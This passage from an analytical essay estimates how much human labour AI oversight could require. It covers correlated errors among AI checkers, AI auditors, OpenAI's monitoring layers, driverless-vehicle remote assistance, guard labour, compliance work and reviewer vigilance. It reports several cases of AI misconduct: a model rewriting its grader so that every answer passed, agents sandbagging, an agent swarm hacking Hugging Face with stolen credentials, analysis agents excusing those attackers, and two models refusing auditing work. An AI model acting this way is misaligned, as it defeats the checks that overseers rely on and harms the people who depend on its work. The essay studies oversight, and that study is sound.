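Restrepo's equation adds machine work to human work as if both produced the same thing. Human and machine checking may differ, however, if an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI system it checks, as Catalini and colleagues warn. The table shows how much these shared blind spots could matter if 2% of an agent's outputs are wrong. In this illustrative example, the person's mistakes are unrelated to those of the agent or the AI checker.

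| Checker | Wrong outputs missed | Share of all outputs that are wrong and get through |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 30% | 0.6% |
| An AI checker with unrelated errors | 10% | 0.2% |
| An AI checker with the agent's blind spots | 60% | 1.2% |
| The unrelated AI checker, then the person | 3% | 0.06% |
| The AI checker with the blind spots, then the person | 18% | 0.36% |

An AI checker that beats people on most material can still do worse than they do on the errors this agent makes. The person also removes more wrong outputs when working after the checker with the blind spots (0.84% of all outputs) than after the other one (0.14%).

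Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the overlap. If two checkers accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a fraction

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 0.5% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the share that both accept rises to about 2.5%. That share can't exceed 5%, the error rate of the better checker.

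Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 models with public weights judge the same true and false statements. After they corrected for the models' general bias toward agreeing, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false statements on average, and for the worst pairs up to 37% of the statements that both accepted were false. Pairing models from different developers, a common precaution, helped little. With one method of reading the models' internal states, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint acceptance of false statements only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint acceptance rose slightly. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm would do better to look for an accurate checker than for one from another company.

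Software can expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models each statement along with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, both must have made a mistake. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers look the same as confident agreement on the truth. A detector trained to pick out shared errors among the agreed answers ranked a shared error above a correct agreement about 82% of the time on familiar material, but only 64% to 66% on new datasets.

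Adding more AI checkers doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested a panel of nine models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI judges with correlated errors are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At the same correlation, a hundred would be equivalent to about 2.5. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one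 model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which model was right.

Better models might not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors. They also make fewer errors, so the number that get past both models could still fall.

These results don't include a comparison with human reviewers. They show that adding more AI checkers helps little, which makes an independent check valuable, but that check doesn't have to come from a person. A simple program that compares the account number on each payment with the supplier's file has none of a language model's blind spots and costs almost nothing to run. People are most useful for errors that neither a fixed rule nor another model would catch. Even then, they help only if they miss fewer of those errors than the machines do, and reviewers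 who learned the job from an AI system's output may make the same mistakes it does.

### What AI auditors catch

Recent tests of AI auditors on records of agents' behaviour are more encouraging. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used records that human reviewers had labelled for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Some agents had cheated on a task to get a good score, which is called reward hacking. For example, OpenAI's o3 model, given a programming task, rewrote the function that graded its work so that every answer passed. Other agents had hidden what they could do, which is called sandbagging, mostly because the testers had told them to. When set to flag 5% of innocent records, the best AI auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

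Whether that is good enough depends on how common misbehaviour is. If 100 of 10,000 sessions involve sandbagging, the auditor finds 80 of them, misses 20 and also flags 495 innocent sessions. Someone then has to sort through 575 flagged sessions, of which about 14% involve sandbagging. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for measuring how often agents misbehave but unsuitable where a firm has to catch nearly every case. The test used human labels as the standard of truth, so it couldn't show an AI auditor doing better than people. Two of the newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the auditing at all.

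People can't always take over the work that AI auditors do badly. After a swarm of agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. The agents had also left 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up without permission. The small team spent about $400,000 on AI analysis and wrote that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

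The analysis agents sometimes favoured the agents under investigation. Semafor describes one case in which an AI analyst failed to identify the use of stolen credentials as clearly malicious. A second then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the agents' own message board. A person noticed the absurdity, which supports the case for human oversight, but it took only a few people to oversee a very large amount of machine analysis.

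### Monitoring inside OpenAI

OpenAI has automated much of the routine monitoring of its own agents, including the first reading of their sessions and at least part of the investigation. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a single model reviewed coding agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers in place by late October: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to what these layers find.

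Other people test the monitoring system itself. OpenAI tries it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Machines have not taken over this skilled oversight work, but the amount of it depends on how often OpenAI changes its models and monitors, so it need not double when the number of agent sessions doubles. OpenAI is not a typical employer because it has unusually cheap access to the best models, though other firms may be able to buy similar monitoring later.

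Machines could take over some of the work of discovering problems that nobody has thought to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, can find unknown kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's systems from the way users respond. People are still involved because their reactions reveal the failures, but they are customers, and OpenAI doesn't pay them for this.

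### Judgment about what matters

A perfect checker could show a firm whether an agent had followed its instructions, but someone would still have to choose the instructions. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish prediction, which AI makes less expensive, from judgment, which is working out how much each possible outcome matters.

Suppose an agent predicts a 10% chance that a $40,000 invoice is fraudulent. The expected loss from paying it is $4,000. Holding it might offend an honest supplier, and the finance manager estimates that harm at $2,000, so the expected cost of holding is $1,800. The agent should hold the payment, as it should whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 in 21, the point at which the two expected costs are equal. If the manager judged the harm to be $10,000 instead, the threshold would be 1 in 5 and the agent should pay, even though its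 prediction is the same.

Cheaper predictions let people make more decisions this way, which should make good judgment more valuable. Catalini and colleagues describe a recent model by Agrawal and co-authors in which AI is a tool that people operate and human judgment is the main limit on the value of its output. They dispute this because agents that plan and learn by themselves are increasingly acquiring the judgment that only people have in the model. An agent that had seen a few hundred of the manager's decisions could probably infer the $2,000 figure and might apply it more consistently than the manager does.

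But predicting what the manager would choose is different from having the right to choose. If the company's owners decide to treat small suppliers more generously, their decision changes the correct figure, and an agent that predicted the old figure perfectly would now be wrong. This authority doesn't come from being good at a task. Restrepo's model assigns each task to whoever does it at the lowest cost, so it can be used to predict what would happen to decision making as a service, but not to determine who should be entitled to decide.

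### Reasons to leave work to people anyway

Even if machines could do everything better, people might keep some work because leaving it to them is efficient, because customers want a person, or because others think a person ought to do it. These reasons differ in how much they protect human oversight from automation.

When work is divided efficiently, people do the tasks in which their disadvantage relative to machines is smallest. Suppose an AI system drafts contracts a hundred times as fast as a lawyer and reviews them four times as fast. While compute is scarce, machines should draft and lawyers should review. If the numbers were reversed, lawyers should draft. Oversight may not be the task in which people's disadvantage is smallest, and METR's 1,300 transcripts suggest that for some kinds of checking it is very large. There may also be too little of the remaining work to provide a living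 wage for everyone who needs a job. In some economic models, wages hold up if the economy keeps creating new tasks that suit people, while in others they fall toward zero.

A preference for people is more likely to last where human effort is part of what the customer is paying for. Chess engines have been stronger than any grandmaster for years, yet people still watch grandmasters. Similarly, someone appealing the loss of a benefit may, besides wanting to win, want to explain their circumstances to a person who can feel sympathy. This could support jobs in hearing complaints and appeals, but it does little for clerks who match invoices, because people don't value an invoice more when a human has approved it. Preferences can also change. Many patients who now insist on a human doctor might accept an AI system if it were much more accurate, and some people may come to prefer machines.

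The moral reason applies most directly to authorising. Many people believe a person should decide whether to fire a weapon or send someone to prison. Some think only people can make moral judgments. Others think someone must be answerable for the decision, or that people owe it to one another not to leave such judgments to machines.

As with the ban on machine judges mentioned earlier, such beliefs won't survive better machines if they depend on results, and they often do. For example, people often defend human judges and doctors on the grounds that they can explain their decisions, but an experienced doctor asked to justify a diagnosis may appeal to intuition, and a machine might one day give the better explanation. Those who would insist on a human decision regardless of results have to accept more wrong decisions when the machine is more accurate. If a human panel gets 8% of asylum cases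 wrong and a machine would get 2% wrong, keeping the panel means six more wrong decisions for every hundred applicants. Some people would still choose the panel, though fewer would if it meant twenty more.

Moral reasons for keeping humans involved also apply to a limited set of decisions, and they are reasons for a person to make the decision more than to do the work around it. A court could let machines assemble the evidence, summarise the arguments and check the precedents, and the judge would then work only a small part of the hours that a case takes today.

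### How many people it takes to set goals

Directing may be the part of oversight that people keep longest, but it may also employ the fewest of them, because the need for it hardly grows with the volume of agents' work. A small group could even decide the general aims of a widely used AI system on behalf of millions of users, though that might be unwise. Many more people could take part, as they do in elections, but this would not be paid work.

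Catalini and colleagues think AI will let one person do what used to take a whole start-up, which could create more jobs for directors by making it possible to run many more businesses. But in a town where 20 firms employ 50 people each, if agents did everything except set the goals and each firm needed one director, 20 of the 1,000 workers would keep their jobs. Employing everyone as a director would take 1,000 firms, each with enough customers to pay its director a living. Some of the new firms might serve tastes too unusual for a larger company to bother with, but many would compete for the same customers using much the same agents.

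A better reason for having many people set goals is that they have local knowledge. Head office can't know that one school needs its deliveries before eight, or that a particular patient would rather have less treatment and more time at home, so agents will need to ask someone close to the case. But often that person is the customer or the patient. A family that tells an AI agent what kind of holiday it wants is doing work that a travel agent used to help with, and is paying for the service.

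## How many people oversight could employ

Directing agents may employ few people, but reviewing their work could employ many more, since every review takes someone's time. The number depends mainly on the escalation rate, the fraction of agents' outputs that firms send to a person.

### The arithmetic of review

Let Q be the number of outputs that agents produce in a day, e the escalation rate, t the time one review takes and H the time each reviewer spends reviewing per day. The number of reviewers is then

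N = Q·e·t/H.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI agents produce 10 billion outputs a day in a country with 160 million workers, about as many as the United States has. If a review takes five minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews, one person can complete 72 a day. Firms would then need about 139,000 reviewers, or under 0.1% of workers, if they escalated 0.1% of outputs to human review, and about 13.9 million, or 8.7% of workers, if they escalated 10%.

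Ten billion outputs a day is about 62 per worker, but it isn't obvious what counts as one output. The 90 messages that Magentic-One's agents exchanged over a trivia question could be 90 outputs or part of a single answer. Counting each message makes Q larger, but t should then be smaller, because reading a message takes less time than checking a whole answer. The number of workers needed depends on the total time spent reviewing. Five minutes may not be enough to find a mistake, and if a proper review took 20 minutes instead, escalating 10% of outputs would occupy 35% of workers.

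The formula also assumes that agents and reviewers work on the same days. If agents run all week and reviewers work five days in seven, firms need 40% more people on the payroll.

Auditing by random sample adds relatively few jobs. Suppose firms divide agents' work into 100,000 kinds and audit a sample of 750 outputs of each kind every quarter. If reconstructing one output takes an hour, and an auditor does six a day on 230 days a year, the audits would employ about 217,000 people, however much work of each kind the agents do.

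### Why firms would escalate less

If agents' output grew tenfold and firms kept escalating 0.1% of it, the number of reviewers would rise from 139,000 to 1.39 million, still under 1% of workers. If firms kept escalating 10%, they would need 139 million reviewers, or 87% of all workers. They could never hire that many, and pay would rise as they tried, at least until compute could do the reviews for less. A high escalation rate would therefore be hardest to maintain when it would create the most jobs.

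Firms would have reasons to escalate less even if reviewers were plentiful. At $40 an hour, a five-minute review costs $3.33. With the earlier figures of a 70% catch rate and $300 per error, it pays for itself only when the chance of an error is above

3.33/(0.7 × 300) ≈ 1.6%.

Now suppose a firm can sort its agent's outputs by risk. One percent of them have a 20% chance of being wrong, another 9% have a 3% chance, and the remaining 90% are almost always right. The firm sends the two riskier groups, 10% of the total, to human reviewers. It then buys a better agent that makes a third as many mistakes in each group. The chance of an error in the middle group falls to 1%, so only the riskiest 1% of outputs is still worth reviewing. The amount of review falls by nine tenths, although errors fall by only two thirds.

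But if the firm moves the better agent to work where an error costs $3,000, the break-even chance of error drops to 0.16%, and the middle group is once again worth reviewing. Review will employ more people only if output grows faster than the escalation rate and the time per review fall combined. Firms have some control over both the escalation rate and the review time.

### Remote assistants for driverless vehicles

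Driverless taxi companies provide some of the best evidence on how these quantities change in practice. Their vehicles have no driver, but a remote assistant can advise a vehicle in a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure. The number of vehicles per assistant is a span of oversight, the number of machines one person is responsible for.

The figures below for the American company Cruise come from Gizmodo, and those for the Chinese rule come from Human Progress. The rest come from the operators themselves: WeRide (2026), Pony AI's *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

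| Operator or rule | Date | Vehicles per remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese regulators' former requirement | Since loosened | About 3 |
| Cruise | 2023 | 15 to 20 |
| WeRide | 2024 | 10 |
| Pony AI (target) | End of 2025 | 30 |
| Waymo | February 2026 | About 43 |
| WeRide | March 2026 | 40 |

WeRide offers the clearest comparison over time because both figures come from the same company. The number of vehicles per assistant quadrupled in about two years, so WeRide needed four times as many vehicles to keep the same number of assistants employed. The company told investors that the change was "making labor cost marginal".

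Comparing different companies is less reliable. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, but some of those vehicles are parked. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, which at an assumed average of 20 miles an hour is 200,000 hours of driving a week, or about 17 moving vehicles for each assistant on duty. If Cruise counted only vehicles in service, each of its assistants had about as many vehicles to support in 2023 as each of Waymo's did in 2026. The jobs also differ, since Pony AI describes an assistant as monitoring 30 vehicles, while Waymo's assistants answer requests and don't watch the vehicles continuously.

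Waymo would need more than 70 employees to keep 70 remote assistants on duty around the clock. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that remote assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four a week. This averages 42 hours a week, so it takes four people to keep one post filled at all times. On the same rota, Waymo would employ about 280 assistants, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

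Driving the same 200,000 hours would take nearly 4,800 people working 42 hours a week, so Waymo has roughly one remote assistant for every 17 drivers it would otherwise need. People also clean, charge and repair the vehicles, but that work isn't oversight. To employ as many remote assistants as it would have needed drivers, Waymo would have to provide 17 times as many rides without increasing the number of vehicles each assistant covers.

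If agents took over every job and needed the same proportion of human attention, today's output would require about 9.4 million overseers, or 5.9% of a workforce of 160 million. This estimate is rough because other work could need more oversight than driving. Engineers have worked on driving for many years, and a vehicle can often pull over and request help, whereas an agent writing a legal opinion may not detect that it needs any. But the number of driverless vehicles each person oversees is still increasing, so the share could also be lower.

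Companies mostly keep the escalation rate secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven American companies the office asked refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so its staffing limits assistants to an average of less than two minutes per ride.

Cruise disclosed more in 2023. Gizmodo reported that a typical Cruise vehicle started a remote session every four or five miles and spent 2% to 4% of its driving time in one. An assistant covering 15 to 20 vehicles would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time. Assistants need some slack because several vehicles can need help at once. If 20 vehicles each need help 3% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 12% of the time, and a lone assistant will have to keep at least one waiting.

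Larger fleets need proportionally fewer spare assistants. If 1,000 such vehicles shared a pool of 43 assistants, the pool would be too small only about 1% of the time. Each assistant would cover 23 vehicles instead of 20, with far less waiting, even if the vehicles themselves did not improve. The number of overseers can therefore grow more slowly than the number of machines even when the escalation rate is constant.

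Governments can limit how many vehicles each person oversees. Under the former Chinese requirement, a fleet the size of Waymo's would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Human Progress attributes the rule to concerns about traffic safety and job losses among taxi drivers, so creating or preserving work may have been part of its purpose. Regulators have since relaxed it, which suggests that staffing rules may not last once companies can show that their vehicles need fewer people.

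The jobs also may not go to the people who lost their work, or even to people in the same country. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote assistants, but half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A city that replaces its taxi drivers with driverless cars might get few of the new jobs.

### Work that already consists of supervising people

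Economies already employ large numbers of people to make others follow rules. In *Guard Labor*, Bowles and Jayadev (2004) use that term for people who enforce rules and property rights rather than produce goods or services. They count supervisors, private guards, police, court and prison staff, the armed forces, and workers who make military equipment. They also count prisoners and the unemployed, because the threat of prison or unemployment influences how everyone else behaves.

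By this definition, guard labour made up 26.1% of the US labour force in 2002. Excluding prisoners and the unemployed, the share was roughly one employee in five. Supervisors were the largest group, at 15.7% of the labour force, up from 11.7% in 1979. In *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, Petach and Wilson (2024) define guard labour as occupations devoted to getting work out of other people, and find that it rose from 19.5% of the labour force in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. Because the definitions differ, the gap between 26.1% and 29.4% doesn't show how much guard labour grew after 2002.

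These numbers show that a rich economy can devote a large share of its labour to supervision, but they are a poor guide to how much AI systems will need. Supervisors do other things as well. As Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge, a foreman who monitors a team also solves its technical problems, and their estimate counts the whole job. More importantly, much of the supervision exists because workers and employers want different things. In their model, a worker chooses a level of effort, e, at which

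u_e = t_e·(v − z).

Here e is effort, not the escalation rate. The left side is the change in the worker's wellbeing from working slightly harder, which is negative because effort is unpleasant. On the right, t_e is the resulting change in the chance of dismissal, which is also negative. The value of keeping the job is v, and the value of losing it is z. Closer monitoring makes dismissal depend more on effort, and higher unemployment lowers z. Either change makes people work harder.

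Nothing in an AI agent's situation clearly corresponds to v − z, since an agent has no wage or home to lose. Agents do sometimes cheat on their tasks, so somebody or something still has to watch them. But a company that finds a fault can change the instructions or replace the model, and the correction applies to every copy, whereas a supervisor has to persuade each employee separately to stop cutting corners.

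If AI agents replace employees, they also remove the need for those employees' supervisors. A call centre with 100 clerks and 10 supervisors that switches to AI agents loses up to 110 jobs, and the net loss is that total minus the number of new overseers. Some of the supervisors may become overseers, but knowing how to motivate a tired clerk helps little in judging a model's output.

Employers have also automated supervision before. Bowles and Jayadev describe how American trucking companies installed trip recorders in the 1980s to track drivers' speed and idle time. This let the companies supervise their drivers more closely without putting a supervisor in each cab. Those drivers slowed down, and independent drivers, who had held an advantage on routes where company drivers were hard to monitor, lost market share.

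Differences between countries suggest that technology alone doesn't determine how many supervisors firms employ. Supervisors made up 4.4% of employees in Sweden and about three times that share in the United States. Guard labour was also more common where incomes were less equal, although a correlation among a few countries can't establish the cause. Two countries with the same AI agents might likewise employ very different numbers of people to oversee them.

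More supervisory jobs would not necessarily help other workers. Petach and Wilson find that when the share of people in supervisory occupations rises in a local labour market, the pay of non-supervisory workers falls.

### Compliance work

Regulatory compliance is a closer parallel, because much of it consists of checking whether work meets a standard and recording the result. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates that the average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance from 2002 to 2014. In 2014 this came to $239 billion. An earlier version (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) gave an average of 1.34% and found that the share had increased over time.

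The OECD's *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity* (2026) puts the US share at 4.0% of wages in 2012 and 4.2% in 2024. An employment-based measure for Europe rose from 3.7% in 2011 to 3.9% in 2023, while Australia's share of wages stayed at about 4.5%. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts tasks related to regulation in every occupation. In simplified form, the share is

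(sum of r·w·L over all occupations)/(sum of w·L over all occupations),

where r is the fraction of an occupation's work that concerns regulation, w is its average pay and L is the number of people in it. Imagine a firm of 100 equally paid people, in which two compliance officers spend all their time on regulation and the other 98 spend 3% of theirs. Compliance then takes 4.9% of the firm's wages, more than twice what the job titles suggest.

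Compliance work is an imperfect guide too. It includes filling in forms and preparing reports, which AI agents can do, as well as judging whether someone has broken a rule. Most of it concerns the conduct of people and companies rather than AI. Some of it overlaps with oversight of AI, for example when a bank has to document how an algorithm approves loans, so adding the two shares would count some of those hours twice.

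The share of labour spent on compliance has changed little, however. In the United States it rose by 0.2 percentage points over twelve years, which in a workforce of 160 million is equivalent to about 320,000 jobs at average pay. New rules can create a profession without much changing the overall pattern of employment. The OECD paper also associates the American increase with a 0.5% fall in labour productivity, and such estimates may make governments hesitate to require more checking.

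Trebbi and colleagues find that medium-sized firms, with around 500 employees, spend about 40% more of their wage bill on compliance than small or large firms do. AI oversight could follow the same pattern if small firms escape the rules and large ones spread the cost of monitoring over many agents. In that case, concentrating agents' work in a few large companies would reduce the number of overseers.

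The next table shows the escalation rate at which AI review would employ as many people as these existing kinds of work. It again assumes each review takes five minutes, and it treats a share of wages as if it were a share of workers.

| Existing US work | Share | Equivalent number of workers | Escalation rate at 10 billion outputs a day | Escalation rate at 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, low estimate, 2002–14 | 1.34% | 2.1 million | 1.5% | 0.15% |
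| Compliance, high estimate, 2002–14 | 3.33% | 5.3 million | 3.8% | 0.38% |
| Compliance, OECD estimate, 2024 | 4.2% | 6.7 million | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| Supervisors, 2002 | 15.7% | 25 million | 18% | 1.8% |
| Guard labour, 2017 | 29.4% | 47 million | 34% | 3.4% |

At 10 billion outputs a day, people would have to review about one output in 20 to create as much work as the OECD estimates compliance does. That seems possible while agents are new to a job and make frequent mistakes. Matching guard labour would mean reviewing one output in three, and at that rate the agents might not save a firm enough labour to be worth buying. With ten times the output, reviewing one in 30 would be enough to match guard labour, but by then firms would have had more time to improve their agents and automate the first round of checks. Review seems more likely to employ a few percent of the workforce than a quarter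 of it, though the share could easily be lower.

### Oversight inside other jobs

So far, workers have mostly taken on oversight in addition to their existing work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They worked in 11 occupations that chatbots seem likely to affect early, including accounting, office clerical work, teaching and software development.

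Where employers did nothing to promote AI, about 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of it. The figure was 17% to 18% at workplaces that encouraged its use, supplied a chatbot or offered training. Of the new tasks related to AI, 35% involved reviewing the quality of its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Multiplying these shares suggests that around 6% of users at workplaces that promoted AI, and 3% at those that did not, had gained an oversight task. The estimate is rough because one person may have several new tasks and some new tasks are unrelated to AI.

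The 35% includes some work that is hard to classify. Many teachers said they now try to detect homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of AI, mostly of this kind. They examine an AI system's output, but mainly to check the student's conduct, so the task resembles guard labour. The 35% also leaves out some oversight. Humlum and Vestergaard classify writing a company's rules for using AI as integration, which accounts for another 26% of the new tasks, but some of that work counts as directing under the definition of oversight used here.

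A new task is also very different from a new job. If 6% of users each spent two hours of a 40-hour week on oversight, oversight would take up 0.3% of all users' working time. Humlum and Vestergaard found no average effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. The same was true of workers who had taken on new AI-related tasks, so employers apparently weren't paying extra for those tasks.

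Some chatbot users changed occupation, most noticeably into IT support and clerical work. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few people switched to affect the average. Neither IT support nor clerical work is an oversight occupation, although both may include oversight tasks.

The study's first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), emphasised how small the economic effects were. The update gives more weight to how work was reorganised while pay and hours stayed stable. Both versions rely on surveys from late 2023 and late 2024, when most people used chatbots to help with their own work, so they can't show how much supervision today's agents require. The share of people with oversight tasks may well have risen since.

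Such an increase would be slow to show up in official statistics. Danish employment records contain each person's occupation, earnings and hours, but not what they do during those hours. An accountant who switches from preparing payments to reviewing an AI agent's payments would still be recorded as an accountant with the same salary and hours. Anthropic could observe its employees' move toward managing agents because it had records of their sessions with Claude, which a national statistics office doesn't have for the whole workforce.

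Counting advertisements for AI auditors or governance managers would help estimate only the number of specialist jobs. Advertised jobs may also go unfilled, and firms seldom advertise when they give an existing employee a new duty. Humlum and Vestergaard have a similar doubt about studies that measure AI adoption by looking for AI skills in job advertisements, since people can use a general-purpose chatbot without having been hired for those skills.

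Guard labour is also hard to count. Bowles and Jayadev warn that Switzerland may appear to need less of it partly because the Swiss enforce rules informally. A Swiss neighbour might deal directly with a noisy party that an American would call the police about, and occupational statistics don't count what the neighbour does.

A better measure would estimate the fraction of each occupation's time that goes into oversight, as the OECD does for compliance. If half of 160 million workers spent a tenth of their week overseeing agents, that would equal 8 million full-time jobs, or 5% of the workforce.

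## Whether people catch the errors

The value of a human check depends on how many errors the person catches. In the invoice examples, reviewers were assumed to catch 70% of errors, but in one large experiment in 2026 people caught fewer than one dangerous action in seven. The share a reviewer catches depends on how long they have been watching, how rare the errors are, what output they have already seen from the machine and how many requests they have approved that day.

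### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers knew about the problem long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a factory or a cockpit can make the operator's job harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

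Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. So an alarm has to do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

It's also hard to supervise a machine that is better at the job. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If a computer decides faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, the operator can't follow each step and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it's unclear why that judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

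Taking over is difficult too. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who steps in when an alarm sounds has no such preparation. The automatic system may also have hidden a fault by compensating for it until the fault was too large to control. Similarly, an invoice agent that silently corrected a supplier's wrong order numbers could hide a failure in the supplier's records.

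Most of this applies to real-time monitoring, when things can go wrong in seconds or minutes. An auditor going through last quarter's payments has time to think, but auditors and approvers also miss errors, for reasons that have little to do with speed.

### Attention that fades

British airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines during the Second World War, and in 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). He had people watch a clock hand and report rare irregularities in its movement. Sessions lasted more than two hours, and even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*. They detected a smaller share of the irregularities as time went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

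*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, shows similar declines in results from three laboratories where people had to find about 30 signals an hour. Overseers of a good agent might have far fewer errors to find. If an agent makes 1,000 payments an hour and gets 0.1% wrong, there is one error an hour to notice.

A falling detection rate doesn't always mean that attention has failed. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) points out that people may simply have become less willing to report what they see. Signal detection theory separates the two by measuring how well someone can tell errors from correct items:

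d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of errors that the person flags, F is the share of correct items that the person wrongly flags, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad payments and wrongly flags 5% of good ones in the morning, but catches 60% and wrongly flags 1% in the afternoon. Then d′ is about 2.5 in the morning and 2.6 in the afternoon. The reviewer can still tell good payments from bad ones about as well, but has become more reluctant to flag them. A break might not help this reviewer, but it might help a lot if their manager stopped complaining about false alarms.

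### Errors that are too rare

In Mackworth's test, a person who looked away for a moment could miss the signal for good. A payment record stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a mammogram does too. Yet people still miss things that rarely appear. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

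This is probably because people learn to stop looking sooner. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, most of these misses come from incomplete searches, in which the person answers "absent" before looking at the part of the image that contains the target.

Better agents could therefore make their reviewers miss a larger share of errors, although fewer errors would get through overall. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, people searching 1,000 bags would miss 35 of 500 targets (7%) if half the bags contained one, and 3 of 10 (30%) if 1% did. The number of targets would fall by a factor of 50, but the number found would fall by a factor of about 66, from 465 to 7. So as an agent improves, the value of reviewing its work falls even faster than its error rate.

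Professionals can also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their ordinary work than in that session. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, but radiologists may also have tried harder in a special session.

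Trained airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity probably doesn't explain all of the 95%, because people who carry weapons through security, or test whether they can, try to hide them. An AI agent doesn't usually hide ordinary mistakes, but an agent that is cheating on its task might hide the cheating.

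Nearly all of this research is about finding objects in pictures, which is different from reading a contract or a computer program. Some of the effect probably remains, though, because a lawyer who has read 200 sound contracts also has to decide when to stop looking for a problem.

### Trusting the machine's answer

Even careful reviewers may accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it, despite other evidence that should have led them to reject it. This tendency is called automation bias. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Margondai and colleagues report that the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. The effect was smaller among more experienced radiologists but still present.

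More accurate AI can make people less careful. Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI assistance of varying quality. Those with the better AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Dell'Acqua and colleagues later found that management consultants using AI did better than those without it on tasks the AI could handle, but were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly on a task just beyond its abilities.

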